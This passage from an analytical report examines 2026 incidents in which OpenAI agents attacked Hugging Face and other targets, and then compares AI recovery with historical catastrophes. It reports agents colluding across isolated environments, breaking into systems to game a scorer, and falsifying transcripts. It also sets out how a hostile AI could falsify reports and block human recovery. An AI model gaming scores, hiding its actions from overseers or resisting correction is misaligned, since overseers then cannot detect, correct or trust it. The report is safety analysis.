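People can also know about an incident without telling those who need to know. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on a swarm of OpenAI agents that targeted a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as saying the industry has no clear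 standard for reporting such behaviour. A developer that keeps an incident quiet may still be able to fix its own system, but anyone else with the same weakness loses time to prepare.

### How the delays compare with the latency in the theory

The formal arguments measure latency, *k*, in decisions, but these incidents are easier to measure in days. The table converts the delays into the 12-hour runs that Buhl and colleagues propose. It also shows how much work one AI system could do during each delay at 30 times human speed, the figure Redwood Research suggests.

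| Delay | Length | 12-hour runs | Work at 30 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the alert of 19 July to the first shutdowns | 5.5 hours | Less than one | 1 week |
| From the start of the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI traced it | 9 days | 18 | 9 months |
| From the Medicare breach until OpenAI noticed | 54 days | 108 | 4.4 years |
| From the Medicare breach until OpenAI told the government | 84 days | 168 | 6.9 years |
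| From Anthropic's earliest breach to public disclosure | At least 91 days | At least 182 | At least 7.5 years |

The agents weren't active throughout these periods, so the last column is only an indication of how much a system could do if it kept running unnoticed.

For the attack on Hugging Face, *k* is roughly 17,000 if each of the 17,000 events counts as one decision and nobody could correct the agents until the last one was over. In the earlier example with a million decisions and a single-decision stake of 0.00001, the agents could then destroy 17% of the total value before the first correction. Christiano's bound would be 170 times the total value and the tighter bound for convex losses would be 1.3 times the total, so neither would be informative. Even this count understates the latency, because after people notice bad decisions, they still have to train the agents on them.

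Developers could probably do much better than this. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and it had switched some of them off for the tests. The response on 19 July took hours rather than weeks. But developers can't assume a short latency just because they retrain often. In the Medicare case, retraining every ten decisions wouldn't have helped for the first 54 days, because nobody knew there was anything to correct.

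### What the agents were trying to do

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

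Many of these agents had received unintentionally impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

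The agents were not trying to disempower anyone, and they left most of the means of recovery alone. Engineers at both companies kept their jobs and expertise. They could still shut machines down, rebuild them and block the model, and Hugging Face had another AI system to help. An agent trying to stay in control would have had reason to attack these means of recovery first. On 19 July, agents held credentials for the tool that raised the alarm, and an agent trying to hide might have tried to disable it.

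The agents interfered with people's ability to notice what was happening. Because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts, they looked for ways to falsify them, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on other AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Their conclusion about motives is still well supported, since the agents under investigation discussed the scorer at length in thousands of messages. But in a future incident, agents with a stronger reason to hide their motives could make a similar investigation much less reliable.

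By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents using the message board were taking part in the attack, but many of their runs ended early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face removed the attackers' access and repaired its systems, so people were responsible for part of the recovery. However, part of the attack may have ended only because the agents stopped running, and a system trying to stay in power would keep running if it could.

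These incidents are therefore evidence about how well people detect and repair harm from agents that didn't plan to prevent detection or repair. They are weak evidence about a strategic system, which would act when people couldn't recover. More incidents of the same kind wouldn't change this much. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Even if these were a random sample and people had recovered fully from all of them, up to 6.6% of such incidents could still be unrecoverable, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample isn't random, however, because people can study only the incidents they survive.

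### Past catastrophes and the loss of potential

History includes disasters far larger than any of these break-ins. To decide whether people recovered from them, we need to know what would count as an unrecoverable loss. Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to limit its potential permanently and drastically. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Such a catastrophe could be extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia.

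Potential in this sense is close to V, because both concern the futures still open to people. The number of deaths doesn't determine whether a loss is existential. If an AI system took power permanently without killing anyone, people could lose most of their potential.

The Black Death is the best-known example of recovery from an enormous loss of life. Estimates of its death toll in Europe range from a quarter to more than half of the population. In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that England had 4.8 million people in 1348 and 2.6 million in 1351. Plague kept returning, and the population fell to about 1.9 million by 1450. It didn't return to its 1348 level until the first half of the seventeenth century, more than 250 years after the first outbreak.

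Most of England's institutions had never stopped working, so they recovered much faster than its population. In 1349, while people were still dying of plague, the royal government ordered workers not to demand higher wages. Parliament turned the order into a statute in 1351. Many labourers would have been better off without the law, but it shows that the authorities could still notice a change, decide on a response and try to enforce it. In terms of the three claims about recovery, enough people survived and they kept the ability to correct things.

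Hiroshima recovered more quickly from a much more concentrated disaster. The atomic bomb of August 1945 killed about 140,000 people by the end of that year. Some trams were running again within days, and by the late 1950s the city had more inhabitants than at its wartime peak. But most of Japan was still standing, so help could come from outside the city. The attacks also stopped, since Japan surrendered nine days after the bombing. If the United States had wanted to prevent anyone from living in Hiroshima again, the survivors' ability to rebuild would have mattered very little.

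Worldwide disasters are harder to judge from examples like these, because no undamaged region would be left to send help. Ord thinks even a loss on the scale of the Black Death would be unlikely to end civilisation everywhere. People in several parts of the world developed farming and cities independently, which suggests that survivors could do so again. They would also start with books, tools and domesticated plants that the first farmers didn't have.

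Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who studied civilisational collapse, asked in 2020 whether a collapse would lead directly to human extinction. She considered disasters that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the world's population. Starting from about 8 billion people, the worst of these would leave 800,000 survivors. She thought extinction was fairly unlikely to follow, partly because survivors could live on stored supplies while they learned to produce their own food.

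It is harder to predict whether people could rebuild an industrial society after a collapse than whether they would survive it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill is fairly optimistic about rebuilding, but worries that people may already have burned too much of the easily accessible coal. Nobody has ever had to industrialise again after a global collapse, so estimates of whether people could do it are based on much smaller cases.

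### Recovery against an opponent

All these arguments for optimism assume that the cause of the disaster doesn't deliberately respond to what survivors do. That is true of plague, which can return, as it did in England, and may evolve after survivors find a measure that works, such as isolating the sick. But a hostile AI system could look for the people who are organising a response, falsify reports or take over a parliament. It could also study any measure that worked and plan a way round it.

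The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a closer comparison, because it combined an epidemic with an opponent who wanted to stay in power. In 1520, the Mexica, the people who ruled the Aztec Empire, drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, inflicting heavy losses. Smallpox then killed many of the city's inhabitants, including the new ruler. The Spaniards returned with a large army of local allies and captured the city in 1521, before the Mexica had enough time to recover.

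Over the following century, the indigenous population of central Mexico fell drastically, perhaps by as much as 90%. It later grew again, and descendants of the Mexica still live in Mexico. But the Mexica state never recovered, because the conquerors controlled the government and the army and used both to prevent its return. Whether this counts as even a partial recovery depends on whether recovery means that some people survived or that the defeated rulers regained control.

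This comparison may understate the danger from an AI system. The Spaniards had a reason to keep many local people alive because they needed them to grow food and work in the mines. An AI system that could run its own factories and power plants might have no such reason. The comparison may also overstate the danger. The Mexica had no experience of smallpox or Spanish weapons, whereas developers can study an AI system before it becomes dangerous, limit what it can reach and prepare for an attack.

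Studies of civilisational collapse could be extended to cases with an opponent. Rodriguez's 800,000 survivors might have a good chance of recovering if the disaster was over and they could farm in peace, but a much worse chance if an AI system still controlled the power stations and tried to stop them from building new ones. The time they needed to rebuild would then matter less than whether they could do it without being noticed or stopped.
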